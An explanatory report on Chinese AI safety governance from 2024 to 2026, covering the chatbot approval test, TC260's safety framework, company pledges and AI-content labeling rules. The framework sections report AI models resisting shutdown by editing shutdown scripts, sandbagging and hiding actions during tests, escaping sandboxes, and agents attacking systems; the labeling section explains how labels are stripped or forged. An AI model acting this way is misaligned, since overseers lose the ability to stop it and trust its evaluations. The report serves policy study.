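# China's AI safety governance, 2024 to 2025: frameworks, labeling rules and global proposals

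## Who makes AI rules in China, and what a chatbot must pass before launch

China governs AI without a single AI law, using general statutes on cybersecurity and data, ministry-level rules for particular kinds of service, technical standards, and company pledges that carry no legal penalty. Chinese authorities extended this system quickly in 2024 and 2025. They turned the test for public chatbots into a national standard, published a framework of AI risks, ordered companies to label synthetic content, and proposed a new international organization for AI.

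Most of the binding rules grew out of China's older controls on online content. In 2024 and 2025, officials and standards bodies also began writing about more extreme dangers, such as AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, where people can no longer effectively supervise, correct or stop an AI system. The chatbot test is a good place to start looking at how far that concern reached the binding rules.

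### The rule-makers and their instruments

Communist Party leaders set the direction, and ministries turn their decisions into rules. The main regulator of online content, data and AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a single office with two names, one as the staff of a Party commission and one as a state agency. Most of the technical detail comes from TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, a standards body that works under the CAC's guidance. Companies also take part in the drafting. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped write the current chatbot standard, which their own products are tested against.

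The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a smaller part in safety rules, though it set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), publishes perhaps more research on AI governance than any of its peers, according to *2024 in Review* (2025) by Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy.

The instruments differ in legal force. Laws passed by the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), or by its Standing Committee rank highest. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI regulation by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as the base. Departmental measures, which one or more ministries issue, rank lower but still bind companies. Mandatory national standards, coded GB,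 are also binding, and one of them accompanies the 2025 rule on labeling AI-generated content. Recommended standards, coded GB/T, are not binding by themselves, but regulators can use them as a test. Technical documents from TC260 have even less formal standing, and voluntary pledges have none. Legal rank can be a poor guide to practical effect, because for most of 2024 and 2025 a TC260 technical document determined what companies had to prove about a chatbot before launch.

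### What the leadership said about AI safety

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting held roughly every five years to set domestic goals. Its decision called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" and treated AI safety as a matter of national and public security, alongside biological security and natural disasters. An accompanying Party study guide warned against sacrificing safety for development.

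China's revised National Emergency Response Plan of 25 February 2025 also lists AI safety among the risks that authorities should monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the plan replaced a version from 2005. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, met to study public safety. Xi Jinping presented AI safety as part of national security, and the Politburo favored "preemptive prevention". In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session devoted to AI, where Xi called for faster work on laws and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. China had already addressed foreign audiences in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a statement of principles that favors a governance institution under the United Nations.

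These texts matter because ministries act on them, but they place no duties on developers. In spring 2025, Concordia AI was still waiting for detailed measures on the safety of the most advanced models.

### Filing and registration

The security assessment requirement for companies comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which is narrower than an earlier draft that would have required every public service to undergo a CAC security assessment (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice, Article 17 covers chatbots and image generators open to the public. The Interim Measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

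To begin filing, a provider assesses its own service or pays an outside agency to do so. The assessment checks the training data, the model's answers and the provider's internal procedures against TC260's requirements. The 2024 document required the provider to mark each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", attach evidence, and obtain signatures from its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal review.

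The report then goes to the regulators, who also get access to the model before launch so they can verify its performance. The provincial cyberspace office and the CAC must both approve. Concordia AI compares the procedure to a licensing regime, which seems fair because a service cannot open to the public until officials agree, even though the term "filing" suggests only a notification.

A company that builds an app on another company's filed model, for example through an API, registers with the local cyberspace office instead of making a national filing. TC260's 2024 document required such companies to use a filed model, so apps built on foreign models that had not been filed in China did not qualify. Once an app is live, its provider must display the underlying model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product page.

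Developers filed 238 systems in 2024, for a total of 302 since the Interim Measures began. Another 446 filings in 2025 brought the total to 748, alongside 435 registered apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of 31 October 2026. New registrations outnumbered new filings by 520 to 497 in the first ten months of 2026, so growth is shifting toward apps that reuse an existing model. The notices count only successful applications, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

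### The test

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document coded TC260-003, first set out the test. Its successor is a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Its introduction expressly ties it to filing and registration. The figures below follow translations of both texts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

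Both versions list 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values". They run from inciting people to subvert state power and harming the national image to promoting terrorism, violence or pornography and spreading false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region, gender or health.
- Five are commercial, among them infringement of intellectual property and disclosure of trade secrets.
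- Seven concern the rights of other people, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information or critical infrastructure.

The numerical thresholds barely changed between the two versions.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | Reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy |
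| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risk questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

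The risk-question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. That makes a minimum of 1,130 questions, three quarters of them about "core values" or discrimination. Providers should refresh the bank every month and keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Assessors ask it 1,000 risk questions and find 70 bad answers, so it passes with 93 percent. It also passes the second test, refusing 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 percent. The third test has 300 questions it should answer, including ordinary ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Because the developer trained the model to avoid politics altogether, it refuses 18 of these, or 6 percent, when the limit is 5 percent. The 2025 standard requires a pass on every output safety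 test, so the chatbot fails on output safety as a whole. The developer now has to get the model to answer more political questions without producing too many answers that the censors would reject.

Under the 2024 document, failing an item did not automatically disqualify an application. The provider could report that it met the requirements in part, explain what it had tried and attach a plan for meeting the rest. It is uncertain how strictly regulators apply the newer standard. In a note to its translation, CSET says it is "unclear how enforceable" the more stringent measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they replace their models.

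The test covers catastrophic risk only incidentally. An answer that explains how to make a nerve agent would probably count as a bad one, under terrorism or danger to health. But the assessors only sample a model's answers to a question bank, and do not measure whether it could give real help to a weapons program, copy itself to another server or deceive its testers. The pass rate also counts all bad answers equally, so a model that gives one usable weapons recipe and 999 harmless replies scores 99.9 percent.

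One sentence in the fourth chapter of the 2024 document told providers to "exercise caution" toward AI that may be able to deceive humans, self-replicate or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. But the required assessment covered only chapters five to eight, so providers did not have to show that they had done anything about these dangers. The 2025 standard omits that sentence, but adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior) and rules for models that run on a user's own device. TC260 addresses loss of control and weapons in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding.

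### Why no comprehensive AI law followed

For a time in 2024, China seemed close to a general AI law. The annual legislative plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, described one as "under preparation" for submission to the legislature, and legal scholars were circulating their own drafts. A group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law released one in March, and several institutes and universities published a second version of their *Model Law* in April. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) summarizes the *Model Law*'s main device, a negative list. Activities on the list would need a license, and all others would need only registration. The scholars hoped this would spare most companies a heavy burden.

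Official plans then became vaguer. In July 2024 an official in the legislature indicated that AI lawmaking would be incremental and rely on existing regulations or minor legislation. In its March 2025 report, the NPC Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research". The legal publisher Chambers describes the change as a shift from a standalone statute toward promoting AI's "healthy development" within the existing legal system.

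The Standing Committee adopted an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, that added an article on AI. While the amendment was still a draft, Rimjhim Singh reported in *Business Standard* that legislators meant it to tighten rules on AI safety and ethics. The article commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. It gives AI safety a place in national law but creates no new test for developers to pass.

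The main argument for a single law is that it would have more legal force. Filing, the strictest control China applies to chatbots, depends on interim departmental measures. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), a China Daily interview with the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, recommends moving the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. A general law could also settle how developers, service providers and users share liability. Another argument concerns catastrophic risk. A model can have a dangerous capability before it is offered to the public, when rules written for public services do not yet apply.

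The same interview makes the case for separate rules. AI applications differ so much between industries that a single statute would tend to be too general, while narrow rules can address a known problem. Court cases, local laws and pilot programs can also show what works before the legislature writes it into national law. Separate rules also fit the way Beijing tends to regulate. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* observes that Beijing often delays sweeping intervention until problems are highly visible, and that this tolerance helped China's internet economy in its early years. Waiting works much better for harms that build up in public than for a sudden, irreversible accident. Zhi and Dai's interview recommends both approaches, with sector rules now and a comprehensive law once conditions allow, so much of the dispute is about timing.

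In 2026, official language again became more supportive of AI legislation. The State Council's plan of 11 May promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development. That promise appears in the preface, but the plan's list of bills includes no AI law, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The Standing Committee's plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), puts AI among the projects that still need research and drafting and will be deliberated if circumstances permit.

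On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, went further and promised to speed up the "AI Law" by name, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). After another of the agency's press conferences, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation but still had no unified national AI law. Cities and provinces have meanwhile begun to legislate for themselves, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news magazine Liaowang, presents their work as exploratory steps toward later national rules.

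## The AI Safety Governance Framework and the companies' safety commitments

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework lists risks, including those that the chatbot test mostly leaves out, and recommends responses to them. TC260 first published it in September 2024 and has revised it each September since. The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" in an announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is not binding, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

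### How the Framework works

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) groups AI risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data, opaque reasoning or a backdoor in a software library. Application risks come from the way people use AI, and TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. A table at the end matches each risk with technical countermeasures and broader governance measures.

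One danger TC260 lists is that AI will make it much easier for non-experts to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It proposes two countermeasures: limiting a service to its intended uses, and tracing what people ultimately use it for. The matching governance measures include grading AI applications by risk and training more safety specialists. TC260 separately asks developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data.

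Version 1.0 ends with guidelines for four groups. Model developers should test regularly and be able to return to an earlier version of a product. Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities. Users in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Ordinary users get simpler advice, such as reading the terms of service. In version 2.0, TC260 reorganized these guidelines around the stages of a system's life, from development to use, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

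Some of the risks are political or economic. The framework has separate entries for "cognitive warfare" and for foreign export controls, which TC260 counts as a supply chain risk because they can cut off chips and software.

TC260 added the third class, derivative risk, in version 2.0. It covers AI's indirect effects on society and the environment, such as job losses or heavy electricity use. Version 1.0 has only two classes and puts social disruption and loss of control under the ethical risks of applications. Geopolitechs mistakenly attributes all three classes to version 1.0.

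In version 1.0, TC260 suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, and requiring safety protection throughout their life cycle, including research and development. It gave no figure for the threshold. Such a register could cover powerful models that a company uses only internally, which the filing system does not cover.

### Loss of control in the three versions

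Version 1.0 lists loss of control last in its final group of risks. TC260 describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans. The table lists one technical countermeasure, emergency controls for AI in key sectors. These controls would do little about a model that escaped from a company's research servers.

TC260 gave loss of control much more prominence in version 2.0 of the framework, released on 15 September 2025. The new version added the governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and warned that AI might suddenly "leap" in intelligence and then seek power, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, under which systems should leave the final decision to people at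 critical stages.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, also point to a proposal for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. They cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considers the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0.

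Citing industry reports, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refused to stop after a shutdown instruction, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue a task. It also describes models that recognized they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behavior makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust the results of safety tests.

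TC260 put this box among the inherent risks of models, next to false outputs and unreliable safeguards. In version 1.0 it had treated loss of control as a possible future event, but it now treats some of the warning signs as defects in existing models. In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, and questions whether humans will keep control of the speed and direction of that development.

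Version 3.0 also has a nine-page appendix on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. The main text covers four sources of trouble: misused identities or permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. TC260 describes how an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack a computer system to help it finish the task.

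In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. The CAC had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May, asking developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior and naming "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

Before version 3.0 came out, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low governance priority and considered it unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

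### Open models, weapons, jobs and risk grading

Version 2.0 also responded to a wave of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. TC260 warned that a flaw in one of these models could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could use open models to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject, but find TC260's only recommendation, better assessment of how flaws spread, "unsatisfying". Their criticism seems right, because looking for inherited flaws does not stop someone from deliberately removing a model's safeguards.

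TC260 was more direct about this weakness in version 3.0, acknowledging that users may remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot send a fix to every copy. It also criticized closed models because outsiders have trouble auditing their safeguards.

Version 2.0 explained the danger from weapons in more detail. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes passages stating that training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that search tools can help a model find more. Both versions included excluding sensitive training data among their countermeasures. This is difficult to apply because much of the relevant knowledge is also part of ordinary chemistry and biology.

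The wording on jobs changed more clearly. In 2024 TC260 wrote vaguely about AI transforming "traditional views on employment". A year later it stated that AI weakens the value of labor and sharply reduces demand for traditional workers. It also warned about the electricity, land and water that data centers use, and about people becoming emotionally dependent on humanlike AI.

Another addition was a way to grade risk. The grade depends on a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

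Suppose a provincial grid operator uses an AI agent to balance electricity supply. Both the use and the scale suggest a high risk grade, because the grid is critical infrastructure and millions of homes depend on it. A grade of "major" seems reasonable if the agent only makes recommendations to a human dispatcher, but there is a strong case for "extremely serious" if it can disconnect power lines by itself. The same model would probably be low risk in a small shop that uses it to write product descriptions. These grades are illustrative, since TC260 leaves each sector's regulators to adapt the system.

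Grading of this kind makes sense for accidents, which depend heavily on where a system operates, but it works less well for misuse. A model that could help someone design a pathogen has the same ability when a shop uses it to write product descriptions, and an employee with bad intentions could ask it for that help.

### How the Framework becomes standards

Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency, NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that mapped out the technical standards needed to apply the Framework.

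The mandatory standard on labeling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The chatbot standard and two others, on training data and data annotation, took effect in November.

On 22 September 2025, TC260 also issued practice guidelines for AI emergencies, which include a system for classifying and grading incidents. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, meaning severe risks from the most advanced models. But the communication channels they set up could eventually help with such risks.

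Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for risk grading. It has since set up a working group for AI safety, which may speed up work on national standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The newsletter also reports that a major state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. So far, standards have come fastest where the Framework overlaps with existing controls on content and data.

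Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 of the Framework is meant primarily for a domestic audience. They point to the standards that followed version 1.0, and to the release of version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week instead of at the UN General Assembly a week later. The Framework could still be mainly a diplomatic document, since TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and published an official English translation. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the Framework is better evidence of what Chinese regulators may do next than a diplomatic statement would be.

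Version 3.0 fits their argument fairly well. TC260 released it at the opening of Cybersecurity Week on 14 September 2026, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists two bodies linked to Chinese internet regulation among the framework's drafters. But TC260 also gave the new World AI Cooperation Organization a role in the framework's principle on international cooperation, so it clearly had foreign readers in mind too.

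### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry group led by the state think tank CAICT. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

Seven months earlier, 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Zhipu was one of them, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The two texts cover much of the same ground:

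| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Name a leader for AI safety and set up a specialized team | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
| Testing | Test models with red teams, who try to provoke failures, before release or an update | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| Risk limits | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and check how close a model is to them |
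| Excessive risk | Set out how to identify and reduce risks | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds |
| Security | Protect data, guard against data poisoning and test infrastructure for weaknesses | Protect unreleased model weights, as a recommended practice |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and a model's abilities and limits | Disclose how the company carries out the commitments and whether outsiders help assess risks |
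| Research | Study risks in frontier uses such as agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements" | Keep improving methods of assessing and reducing risks |

The commitments differ most in what a company promises to do when a test reveals a serious risk. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives a novice real help with making a nerve agent, and no safeguard fixes the problem. A Seoul signatory should already have set a threshold for this kind of risk. If the model exceeds it, the company has promised not to deploy the model and, in the extreme case, not to develop it. An AIIA signatory has promised to test the model and manage the risk, but not to stop at any particular point, so it could release the model without clearly breaking its commitments.

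The AIIA text is more specific elsewhere. Signatories promise to encrypt operational data, prepare for security incidents and take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases. The testing clause prioritizes reliability in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law, and does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

Neither the AI Safety Governance Framework nor the companies' December 2024 safety commitments include penalties, so their effect depends largely on what companies disclose. In July 2025, the AIIA effort produced disclosures of how companies had complied. It is disputed whether a later AIIA text was a second pledge or only a work plan, which would leave the December 2024 commitments unchanged.

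### Red lines and yellow lines

A Chinese framework with explicit stopping points also appeared in July 2025, when Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for companies to adopt voluntarily. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and a yellow line gives early warning. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy a model routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The framework is much closer to the Seoul commitments than to the AIIA text.

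Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the method to recent Chinese and American models in a technical report that month, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The researchers judged each danger by the setting in which people would use the model, the possible source of the threat and the abilities the model would need to cause harm.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models also stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models crossed it. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation because they could influence people effectively. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks, and called for more detailed study.

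These results are now old. Concordia AI, which runs a platform for monitoring frontier AI risks, reported in August 2026 that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

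### What DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published

The leading Chinese developers now publish more about their safety work. In 2025, Alibaba released a report on its alignment measures, red teaming and content-screening tools, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI covered Z.ai's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training task instead of doing what the developer intended. A staged release is especially useful for an open-weight model, since a company cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

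In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. The highest grade for any company was a C-plus, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The index mostly covers a company's practices and disclosures, while Concordia AI's platform tests the models themselves. A company could therefore improve its index grade by publishing more without making its models any safer.

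## How AI-generated content must be labeled, and how the rule is enforced

Labeling AI-generated content is a legal duty in China, whereas the AI Safety Governance Framework and the companies' pledges are voluntary. The CAC and three other central agencies, responsible for industry, policing and broadcasting, issued the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. These Labeling Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with GB 45438-2025, a standard that sets details such as the size of the lettering. The standard is China's first mandatory national standard on AI, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). Both the Measures and the standard deal with deception and do not limit what a model can do.

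### The problem and the earlier rules

Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* recounts three of the widely shared fakes that preceded the rule. During the October 2024 holiday, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, people shared an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble. In March, a man surnamed Xu used an app's AI feature to write a false story about a celebrity gambling away a fortune, and police detained him for eight days.

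A label could have helped people who heard the fake Lei Jun audio. It would do much less against blackmail with face-swapped indecent photos, which Conventus Law's commentary on the draft also mentions. The blackmailer has no reason to add a label, and the victim already knows the photo is fake.

Chinese rules from 2019 required prominent labels on some synthetic audio and video, and rules from 2021 required platforms to add any that were missing. In 2022 the CAC and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar technology. These rules introduced the two kinds of label still in use: explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which a computer reads from the file. The 2023 Interim Measures extended labeling to generative AI services, but companies still had no common technical method.

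The CAC published a draft of the labeling rule in September 2024. Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) described the draft's aim as protecting national security and public interests. The final text's statement of purpose omits national security and adds the "healthy development" of AI. The police are still among the agencies that enforce the rule.

### Who has to do what

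The service that generates the content has the most duties. According to AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), it must add an explicit label wherever its output could confuse or mislead the public, including in files that users download. It must also put an implicit label in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored inside the file), whether or not the content could mislead anyone.

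The only exception for explicit labels is when a user asks for a copy without one, for example to use in a design. The service may provide it if the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labeling. The service must keep a log, including who received the copy, for at least six months, and the implicit label stays in the file. Some companies charge for this. OCPL found that Dreamina, a ByteDance image and video generator known in China as Jimeng, watermarks output for free users but not for paying users.

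App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and check its labeling materials. In November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can submit declarations for such apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labeling tool. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The ban on forgery matters because a false AI label could discredit a genuine video. The Labeling Measures set no penalties, so regulators have to punish violations under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

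### What the standard requires

The wording of a written or spoken label must include "AI" or "artificial intelligence", plus "generated" or "synthesized". The other main requirements, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, depend on the medium:

| Content | Form of the explicit label | Position | Size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised "AI" | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | Clearly legible |
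| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters at least 5% of the image's shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short) | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | Speech at normal speed, about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame, optionally repeated later | Letters at least 5% of the frame's shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |

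Chatbots and similar services can instead show a permanent notice next to the content or elsewhere on the screen.

On a phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, the visible label's letters must be at least 54 pixels high. The label can disappear after two seconds, so a clip taken from later in the video may carry no visible label. The metadata is meant to identify such clips as AI-generated.

An implicit label is a short string of text under the heading "AIGC", for AI-generated content. An invented app called DemoVideo might write this one:

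```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"DemoVideo",
"ProduceID":"DV-000871",
"ReservedCode1":"9f2c41d07ab3",
"ContentPropagator":"DemoVideo",
"PropagateID":"DV-000871",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

- **Label** records how certain the AI origin is: 1 for confirmed, 2 for possible and 3 for suspected.
- **ContentProducer** is the name or code of the service that made the content. TC260 published a separate guide to these codes.
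- **ProduceID** is the unique number that this service gives the content.
- **ReservedCode1** is space for the producer's own security data, such as a digital signature.
- **ContentPropagator** is the name or code of the platform that spreads the content. The generating app puts its own name here first.
- **PropagateID** is the platform's unique number for the content. At first it repeats the producer's number.
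- **ReservedCode2** is space for the platform's security data.

The two reserved fields can hold a signature but may be left empty. Without a signature, anyone who knows the format could write a plausible entry. A signature can reveal that an entry was changed, but it doesn't help if someone deletes the whole string.

### One video, from app to platform

Suppose someone uses DemoVideo to make a ten-second clip of a flooded street. The app puts a visible label on the opening frame and writes the entry above into the file. The user then uploads the file to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

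Douyin checks the metadata and finds the value 1, so it treats the clip as confirmed AI content and must display a notice near it. In *The Label Mandate*, Xiong describes this notice as a small, semi-transparent line in the lower left corner of the screen that reads "This work contains AI-generated content." Douyin also replaces the last platform name and number in the metadata with its own. If the user reposts that file on Weibo, Weibo can overwrite Douyin's details, because the rule only requires a record of the latest platform. The file would then show where the clip was made and where it last appeared, but not that it had been on Douyin.

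The user might instead export the clip through editing software that drops the metadata before uploading it. If the user declares at upload that AI made the clip, Douyin must tell viewers that it may be AI-generated, and the value becomes 2 despite the user's declaration. If the user declares nothing but Douyin finds a visible label or other traces of AI, the clip counts as suspected and the value is 3. If Douyin finds nothing, the clip is published without a notice.

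Sources disagree on whether platforms must try to detect AI-generated content. OCPL describes detection as a duty. But Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network management technology bureau, wrote in February 2026 that the system does not make detection mandatory, in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The text of the rule fits Yu's reading better, since the duty to label suspected content begins only once a platform has detected something. This gives platforms an incentive to look less carefully so that they have less to label. Regulators have had to use enforcement campaigns to push platforms to improve detection.

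### Where labels fail

A screenshot, a change of file format or a new upload can be enough to remove metadata. Huanqiu's *网店3个月内遭遇9起AI造假退款*, a report on refund fraud, describes a fruit seller in Jiaxing who received nine refund claims in three months, with photos of rotten or shriveled citrus. His daughter noticed what looked like the remains of a cropped watermark on one of them. The shopping platform rejected their appeal and told them it could not determine whether AI had made the pictures. The orders came to less than 1,000 yuan, too little for a criminal fraud case.

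A digital watermark, embedded in the pixels or sound, survives some of these changes. The Labeling Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, which the CAC attributes to technical difficulty and cost. *SynthID-Image*, a 2025 paper on Google's watermarking system, describes metadata as vulnerable to removal but also warns that attackers can remove or fake many watermarks. Requiring watermarks would therefore prevent more casual removal but would not stop a determined forger.

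Detection software is the last resort, and it struggles with content that is only partly AI-generated. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91 percent on fully AI-generated images but only 55 percent when AI had edited part of a real one. Accuracy can also fall by up to 40 percentage points on images from a model the detector was not trained on. Detectors also hurt people who did not use AI when they flag human work as AI-generated. Some digital artists in China now livestream their work to prove they made it themselves.

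Other content is never labeled. The Labeling Measures require online services to add labels, so when a person runs an open-weight model on a home computer, there is no provider to add one. That person must still declare the content when posting it, but the platform has no metadata to check. Foreign services cause a similar problem. The overseas version of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model produces clips without a watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

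### Evidence on compliance and effect

According to official figures in Yu's article, four months after the rule took effect, major AI services had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content and given users more than 1 billion labeled files, and major platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items. In a survey by TC260's secretariat one month after the rule took effect, 76.4 percent of respondents had noticed more labels and 60 percent thought the labels helped them identify AI content.

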